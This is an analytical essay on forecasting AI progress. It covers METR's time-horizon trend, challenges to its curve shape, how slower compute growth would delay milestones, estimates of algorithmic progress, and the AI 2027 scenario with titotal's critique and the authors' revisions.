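In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, or logistic curve, to the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. This S-shaped curve is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, and then flattens. METR's original paper had also fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

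Ge and colleagues' sigmoid fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. The sigmoid was fitted by minimising errors in minutes, so GPT-2, with a horizon of about two seconds, hardly affects the fit, and the eight models released since September 2024 almost entirely determine it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also say that they are offering a plausible alternative and do not claim to have refuted METR.

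A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so later models can test the forecast. On METR's first task suite, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) had one of 109 minutes. The fitted curve typically misses by about five minutes, so it must be near 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June and level off near 200.

Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data, scored 289 minutes on the same suite. METR published that score on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. The score alone doesn't disprove the sigmoid, because its interval starts at 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 does disprove it, because the lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes. Opus 4.6 was tested on the newer suite, where scores run somewhat higher, but raising the sigmoid's ceiling by 55%, the largest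 upward revision for any model, would bring it to only about 310 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second, more interesting model, in which two technologies multiply each other:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b\,(1+\gamma_2\, r)$$

Here *b* is the ability of the base model, *r* is the contribution of reasoning (training a model to work through a problem at length before answering), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. *b* and *r* each follow their own S-curve. The paper proves that a product of several S-curves, spaced out in time, looks exponential at first. Growth slows as one technology after another passes its midpoint, and stops after the last. On this view, METR's straight line results from a series of separate inventions, each arriving as the gains from the previous one run out, and it will continue only as long as new ones arrive.

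In their fit, base models passed the midpoint of their curve in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its midpoint in June 2026. Their forecast diverges from METR's at the start of July 2026, when METR's original trend, which doubles every seven months, stood at about five hours. With reasoning halfway up its curve and base ability mostly levelled off, the horizon could at most roughly double from there, to about ten hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a 40-hour work week is four times that. If the estimated human times were too long by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, Astra's horizon would still be about 17 hours.

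So both versions of the plateau have failed as forecasts. The idea behind the second has not been disproved, because Ge and colleagues said that progress would level off unless there was another breakthrough, and left it to others to judge how likely that was. Supporters can always say that there was one. To test the idea, someone would have to define "breakthrough" in advance.

The episode supports METR's objection that small changes in early data give logistic fits very different ceilings. One more model, released within a week of the last one used in the fit, made a ceiling of 200 minutes implausible.

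### Whether the doubling time is shrinking

The evidence for superexponential growth is that later starting years give shorter doubling times on both suites, as the table of doubling times shows. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw the same pattern in individual years. Greenblatt estimated that the doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first eight months of 2025.

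Growth may have switched once, from a slower exponential to a faster one, when companies began to train reasoning models in 2024. This is a simpler explanation than a continuously shrinking doubling time, and Epoch AI finds that several other measures also sped up that year. If there was a single switch, any window that starts later contains less of the slow period and gives a shorter doubling time, even though the new rate is constant. If growth were still accelerating, the doubling time would keep shortening after the switch. The 3.6 months reported in November 2026 is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024. The task suites differ, so this doesn't prove that growth slowed, but it doesn't support the idea that the doubling time is still falling.

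A single switch also fits how companies were training reasoning models. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers pass a check. This training started with a small share of companies' computing budgets, so they could expand it much faster than the budgets grew, but only until it took up a large share.

Predictions of faster progress in 2025 proved too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that much more reinforcement learning could produce an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The gap was larger at 80% reliability, the level used in the forecast scenario AI 2027. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and another LessWrong user replied that the scenario's superexponential line showed four hours at the end of that year. The longest 80%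 horizon METR had published by the end of 2025 was 32 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was less than a seventh of the scenario's figure.

Superexponential growth could still begin later. The main arguments for it concern AI that speeds up AI research, or an AGI that can handle tasks of any length. The measurements from 2019 to 2025 could not have shown either, so they give little information about when such growth would start.

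### Equal multiples, unequal gains

Everyone in the dispute over curve shape accepts METR's vertical axis, on which a tenfold increase is the same distance anywhere. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October 2026, questioned the axis. Their finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI comes from replacing the logarithm of human time in METR's equation with a flexible function *f*, which turned out to be nearly flat over that range:

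$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

In this equation, α is the AI's ability, β is now the same for all AIs, and *f* converts the time a person needs for a task into the task's difficulty for an AI. In METR's method, *f* is a straight line.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds 0.2 units of difficulty inside the flat region and one unit outside it. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30, inside the flat region, takes 3.3 doublings and so requires about 0.7 units more ability. Raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, outside the region, also takes 3.3 doublings but requires 3.3 units. If AI gains one unit of ability every six months, the first tenfold increase takes about four months and the second about 20.

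To test whether the curved version is an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from a fit to the other four. The curved version was more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. The advantage came mostly from AIs of the GPT-4 generation, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's published intervals. For the strongest AIs, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

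The flat region could account for part of the speed-up since 2024. On version 1.1, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. That is one doubling every 80 days, mostly across the flat region. From there to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, each doubling took about 113 days, close to the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Both figures are calculated from pairs of noisy points. GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, which counts against this explanation, because horizons then barely moved for the first 14 months in which leading models were in the flat region. But the 89-day doubling time, the fastest in METR's table, starts with models in the range where minutes are easiest to gain.

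Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their ability scores, α, to fit METR's chart. The scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did, which they describe as a coincidence. METR's method may in effect have been measuring ability and labelling it in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but it isn't part of their model, because it comes from plotting the estimates against release dates. Forecasters still need to know the shape of *f* beyond 30 hours. AI will reach the work-month later than the formula predicts if difficulty rises steeply there, and sooner if there is another flat region.

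### Other fields, messy work and reliability

The time a task takes humans is a useful scale only where it predicts whether an AI will succeed, as it generally does on METR's software tasks. METR found little relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In other fields where it has made estimates, METR found similar exponential trends at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. At seven months per doubling, a field whose horizon is ten times shorter lags by almost two years, so a date for software engineering is a poor guide to the date for work in general.

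Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Its original paper found that AIs did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Naam's comparison with the AI companies' internal data also suggests that AIs do worse on real work. According to Faisal, it puts the horizon for real work at 80% reliability at about nine minutes in Google and 16 minutes in OpenAI.

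METR's November update added open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR does report progress on evaluation design, from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. Forecasts of automated research depend most on open-ended work of this kind, but no doubling time exists for it. There are few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends for them will remain hard to establish.

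Many jobs also need a success rate far above 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The logistic curve gives a rough estimate of the gap, although it is least reliable at such extremes. On that curve, the imaginary AI with a two-hour horizon at 50% has a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, 7.7 doublings lower. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others. In that case, the AI's successors would reach two hours at 99% about four and a half years later if horizons double every seven months, or about two years and nine months later if they double every 131 days.

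## What happens to the forecasts if computing power grows more slowly

METR's trend describes how fast the time horizon has grown but not why. AI companies were expanding their computing power, or compute, over the same years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If the horizon grew because compute did, anyone who extends the trend is assuming that companies can keep increasing their compute at that pace.

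### Two explanations for one straight line

The past is a poor guide to how much compute mattered, because spending, compute and algorithms all grew together. Suppose compute grew fourfold a year, which is two doublings, while the horizon doubled every seven months, or about 1.7 doublings a year. One explanation is that only compute matters, and each doubling of compute adds 0.86 doublings to the horizon. Another is that compute is irrelevant, and new ideas add 1.7 doublings a year. Both explanations fit the record equally well, as does any mixture of them. But if compute stopped growing, the horizon would stop growing under the first explanation and continue at the same rate under the second.

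To separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, researchers look for cases in which compute changed and methods didn't. Some developers release families of models trained in the same way at several sizes, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Comparing the models in a family shows what extra compute does on its own, but not where better algorithms come from. Developing those algorithms also takes compute, because companies test new methods by training models with them.

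### The compute-slowdown model

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker built a model with both roles for compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. It has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

In the first equation, *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the gain from better algorithms, so *AC* is effective compute. The second equation comes from the economics of research. Algorithms improve faster when companies use more compute for experiments (*E*), and a positive β means each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

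Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. Suppose experimental compute grows steadily. If algorithms improve too quickly, *A*^β outruns *E*^λ and their growth slows; if they improve too slowly, it speeds up. It therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, *g*. The horizon's growth rate is then

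$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If ε is constant, everything in front of *g* is constant too, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. These are logarithmic rates, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth. A horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every 14, and the five doublings from Claude Opus 4.5 to a work-month would take almost six years instead of three.

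Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant from the roughly constant growth rates of the horizon and OpenAI's research compute up to 2025. They also checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the logarithm of the horizon rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too little data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute made the horizon a little under three times as long. The check is modest evidence because most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

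METR's later figures cast doubt on the first of those facts. The time horizon's doubling time is a third shorter for AI models since 2023 than for all models since 2019. The forecasting model can explain that difference only if research compute grew about one and a half times as fast in the later period. Otherwise, something else made the horizon grow faster, and reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate.

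The model also leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the bottleneck, so extra researchers, human or artificial, would not speed up algorithmic progress at all. They state that this rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Their forecasts would stop applying if such an explosion started.

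One version of the model adds human researchers, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But it still leaves out the feedback that matters for an intelligence explosion, because better algorithms increase the amount of work AI can do but not the number of human employees.

### Delays under OpenAI's plans

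To turn the formula into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with extending the trend |
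|---|---|
| One week at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One month at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month at 80% reliability | 7 years |

The delays differ because a slowdown affects only the doublings still to come when it starts. If each of those takes 21 months instead of seven, it adds 14 months to the delay. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about two and a half doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, so an 80% milestone would need about two and a half more slow doublings than the same milestone at 50%. Those extra doublings would add almost three years to the delay, which is about the difference between the last two rows.

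The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the delay for the one-week horizon rose from two years to seven, because each step in ability then needed more compute than the one before.

AI has already reached that milestone, ahead of either date. METR's results from November 2026 show recent models with a time horizon of about a work week, roughly a year and a half earlier than the old trend of doubling every seven months would have predicted. This shortens the projected delays, because more of the doublings needed to reach a work-month have happened while compute was still growing fast. It doesn't test the link between compute and the time horizon, since the slowdown in compute growth in OpenAI's plans hasn't begun.

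### How fast algorithms improve

A forecaster who thinks that algorithms improve regardless of compute will expect a milder slowdown, and how much milder depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual way to measure this improvement. On a graph of capability against training compute, each set of methods has its own line. Better methods shift the line to the left because they need less compute to reach the same capability, and the size of the shift is the algorithmic gain.

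Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the shift with the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{training compute}) + b$$

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Three generations of Llama gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

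The estimates range from no gain to a 50-fold gain, and most of this uncertainty comes from *k*. The first two Llama generations imply yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. If *k* is low, compute contributed little, so algorithms account for more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 points a year, and better algorithms alone would have given about 0.3. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at a little over half its previous speed. The estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the speed could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths of what it was.

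*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho, estimated a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues assumed that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, and said that they had too little data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues found that the assumption fails for the most important innovations. To find where the 22,000-fold gain came from, they trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most of these innovations saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Even when Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for innovations they could not test, the total stayed under 100-fold.

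Most of the missing gain appeared only at larger scales. After 2017 the transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2023 compute levels. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, added a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

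If these results are right, part of what looks like a steady flow of inventions is a few old ones becoming more valuable as companies train larger models. Slower compute growth would reduce this gain and make new inventions of this kind harder to spot, because they look unimpressive in small tests. But much of the transformer's benefit would have arrived even if training runs had stopped growing in 2017, because by the same extrapolation it already had a 77-fold advantage at that year's compute levels. The experiments are also a long way from current practice. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they cover neither reinforcement learning nor anything invented after 2023.

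### The size of the gain matters less than its cause

The next table compares the estimates. Compute growth is assumed to halve on the logarithmic scale, from 4.1-fold to about 2.0-fold a year, while algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Speed of progress if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 67% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8x | 71% |
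| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 74% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 78% |

If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute, as in the compute-slowdown model, the last column is 50% in every row. At METR's seven-month doubling time, the five doublings from Opus 4.5's time horizon to one work-month would take 35 months with no slowdown, 45 with the highest of these estimates, 52 with the lowest, and 70 if algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. Forecasters would therefore gain more from knowing what drives algorithmic progress than from a better estimate of its yearly rate.

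Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the case in which compute hardly grows and AI does the research. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Past data overstate that improvement if it relied on ever larger training runs. Davidson thinks the overstatement is probably small, because companies are likely to compare each new model with a fairly recent one, and training runs don't grow much in between. In an example with invented numbers, a year's new algorithms look about three times as efficient as the old ones in that year's larger run, and 2.5 times as efficient at the previous year's scale. Comparing new models with the much older LSTM would be far more misleading, but companies don't need to use such an old baseline. The size of the overstatement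 is unknown, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to measure it.

### Anthropic's small training runs

In 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded that growing compute had "likely dominated" recent gains. By contrast, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

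That is less than many outsiders had thought. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and at 4.1-fold growth a year, training would have taken more than 10²⁷ by 2026. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the claim covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more.

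Some of the gain came after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Radar Digital attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so the example doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods.

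Kaplan's figures suggest that limiting the size of training runs may matter less than it seemed. The thread's author worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would be easier to evade than their designers assumed. Nesov thinks this depends on where dangerous abilities begin, and guesses that even with the newest methods, training a model as capable as Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ operations.

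A general shortage of compute would affect more than final training runs, which take up only a small part of a company's compute (Whitfill and colleagues assume about a tenth). Companies can use much of the rest for experiments that produce better algorithms, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Kaplan's view that algorithms drove recent progress is therefore compatible with Whitfill and colleagues' view that progress would slow without more compute.

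How much progress would slow depends on whether researchers can make up for the missing compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, halving research compute would cut the speed by 27%, and 76% more labour would restore it. If AI can supply that labour, a compute shortage would slow progress much less than it does in the compute-slowdown model.

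### How long compute can keep growing

Data centre construction showed no sign of slowing in mid-2026. *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's page of collected findings, reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year) since August 2024, when xAI opened its Colossus 1 site. Epoch's analysis of such sites runs through 2028.

The leading companies' compute has also grown faster than the industry's as a whole because they have taken a larger share of its chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and the total is probably under half even with the AI labs inside Google and Meta, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. This source of growth will run out, because a group of companies with a quarter of the world's compute can double its share only twice before reaching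 100%. Epoch expects that the top labs may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as total production.

To keep up the old pace from then on, the whole industry would have to expand faster, and its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as in Cotra's 2020 model, quadrupling compute each year requires tripling spending each year. After two years, spending would reach roughly $10 trillion. Gundlach and colleagues note that energy supplies, chip production and regulation could all limit growth sooner.

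AI companies use the same chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch found in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Serving that demand leaves less compute for experiments, though it also brings in money for more chips. Companies also delay some training by choice, and Nesov notes that Anthropic has put off a pretraining run until January 2027.

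Money may run short before chips do. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's revenue is stagnant and that the company is forecast to burn through $45 billion in cash. Whitfill and colleagues calculated their delays on the assumption that OpenAI can pay for its plans and that its compute keeps growing quickly until about 2028. If growth slowed a year earlier, and each doubling of the horizon then took 21 months instead of seven, every later milestone would slip by another two years.

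## AI 2027: a forecast, its critics and its revisions

The compute-slowdown model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. That feedback drives the events of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming in March 2027, superintelligence follows the same year, and AI takes over the whole economy a year or two later. The scenario has two endings, and whether humanity survives depends on government policy.

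The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a reputation as a forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a blog post he wrote in 2021 as a "basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. OpenAI hired him a year after the post, and he left in 2024. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first weeks.

### The scenario's date and the authors' medians

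In March 2027, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The definition also requires that the company be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

None of the authors gave this an even chance of happening by March 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Eli Lifland, who built the timelines model with Nikola Jurkovic, had a median of 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. The mode comes before the median when an event can't happen much sooner than expected but could happen decades later. In one version of Lifland's model, the most likely year was 2026 and the median was August 2027, but a tenth of the simulations gave dates after 2039.

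Several newspapers missed the distinction when they reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. They compared the 2027 date in the scenario with the median from a newer model, which the group's website displayed with Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI, defined as TED-AI, had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

### Two methods for one milestone

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, using two methods. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten work-years on METR's tasks, partly because those tasks are much tidier than real work. Jurkovic guessed six weeks. Both gave about equal weight to a constant doubling time and to one that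 shrinks by 10% with each doubling, with a 10% chance that doublings would get longer instead. They then added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted one month because companies' internal models are better than those they sell.

The shrinking doubling time makes the choice between a target of ten work-years and one of six weeks much less important. Starting from 15 minutes, it takes about 16 doublings to reach ten work-years and about ten to reach six weeks. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the longer target takes 28 months longer to reach. Under the 10% rule, it takes less than eight months longer.

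The model then speeds up progress, because AI helps with the research. In Lifland's version, AI initially makes algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast as they would without it, rising to 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. Half of all progress comes from algorithms and half from growing compute, which AI doesn't speed up. Total progress when the coder arrives is therefore 4.75 times as fast as it would be without AI.

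The table shows how the two kinds of acceleration change the date when every other input is at Lifland's median. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the dates with research speed-ups, and the others come from adding up the doublings.

| Growth of the horizon | Without research speed-ups | With research speed-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | mid-2031 | September 2028 |
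| Each doubling 10% shorter | mid-2028 | January 2027 |

At these settings a date close to the scenario's requires both. Without either, the superhuman coder arrives four and a half years later.

Lifland put more trust in the other method, benchmarks and gaps. It first forecasts when AI will match the best human working for eight hours on each task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then estimates how much more progress an AI would need before it could do the real job. These gaps are measured in months of progress at the speed of 2024. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied a second set of estimates.

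| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Handling month-long tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Working in very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Learning the company's own work | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Research speed-ups then shorten the total, as in the simpler method. Lifland's median was December 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032. They disagree most about work without automatic feedback. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores about ten times as often as human experts did. FutureSearch adds in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that any forecast made inside a fixed model tends to leave factors out. Lifland agreed enough to set his overall median more than a year later than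 the median from either method.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the model's code. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* focused on the shrinking doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it is at the start. A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, and the median moved only to 2035. Yet Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed the reduction at 10%, with no range of uncertainty.

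The arguments for this curve were also weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, so correcting for it would flatten the trend. Lifland agreed to delete the argument.

titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. It implied that in 2022 algorithms had improved at about 0.6 times the speed they would have had without any AI, as if the chatbots of the time had been holding researchers back. The median superexponential curve also missed METR's measurements of earlier models.

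The write-up also differed from the code. It fits an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores and projects that AI will match the best human in 2026, but the simulation never uses this curve. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first wrote that the write-up didn't mention these ranges, but withdrew the criticism after finding them in a table. The S-curve was also mostly an assumption, because Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed its ceiling. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that RE-Bench scores had already almost stopped rising.

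titotal's most general objection was that 11 data points cannot tell such curves apart. Two superexponential curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's data about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal drew six curves in all, each with a plausible story behind it. They reached Jurkovic's six-week target at dates from mid-2026 to 2031, except for one that never reached it. Two of the six have since failed, because they had AI completing six-week tasks with 80% reliability by mid-2026. One of those two was the superexponential curve from the AI 2027 model itself, with Jurkovic's median settings.

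### What the authors conceded and what they defended

The group had offered to pay for useful criticism and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that the corrections together moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

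Johnson observed that the model ignored diminishing returns to software research. Including them added 13 months, half of that delay. Smaller changes brought the median to February 2029.

The last nine months came from a bug behind the impossible result for 2022. Let *x* be the share of the progress towards a superhuman coder that AI has already made. The code and Lifland's intention differed as follows:

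$$\text{published: } 1.1\left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{x} \qquad \text{intended: } 1 + 0.1\left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{x}$$

Both formulas multiply the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. Halfway, the multiplier is 3.06 in the published formula and 1.87 in the intended one. Over the whole path, the published formula shortens the wait by about 48% and the intended one by about 35%. Before the starting point, where *x* is negative, the published formula falls below 1, while the intended one stays above 1 because only the amount above 1 shrinks.

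With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fitted METR's past data much better. The AI Futures Project admits that this was largely luck, because nobody had run the model backwards before publication. The exponential version fitted the earliest models worse than before.

The group still defended the shrinking doubling time, and said it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. One reason was METR's point that an AGI could have an infinite horizon. Another was that very long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 may take less new ability than going from one minute to two. Lifland also compared the 10% rule with his own sense of how much harder longer projects are. His estimates implied that each doubling should be about 7% easier than the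 last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. Lifland doesn't call this strong evidence, and it is based on his intuitions about human projects rather than measurements of AI.

The group had a good answer to the nanosecond experiment. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a far shorter horizon should also start with a far longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. But this makes the forecast depend even more on today's doubling time, for which Lifland and Jurkovic gave a range of 2.5 to 9 months. Under the 10% rule, the horizon becomes infinite in April 2027 if the doubling time is 2.5 months and in September 2032 if it is 9 months.

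The group also apologised for a graph it had used to publicise the scenario. The graph's curve didn't come from the model, and a separate coding error made it rise faster in 2025 than the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. When GPT-5 fell below the curve that August, part of the gap was therefore due to errors in the curve.

The two sides still disagree about what such a model is good for. titotal thinks nobody should base major life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The group replies that anyone deciding whether to start law school is already making an assumption about AI, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable up to a point, but correcting this model's errors moved its median by more than two years, so a single date from it deserved very little weight.

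### Later, then sooner again

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then follows the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The group still used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require.

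The AI Futures Project also used the new model to forecast the old milestone, the superhuman coder. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast was December 2031, five years later than in the old superexponential version. About two years of the delay came from smaller research speed-ups before that point. Slower growth in compute and staff added one year, and so did the need for compute to run experiments. The remaining year came from new parameter values, including 0.6 years because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected. New evidence about AI therefore accounted for only a small part of the delay.

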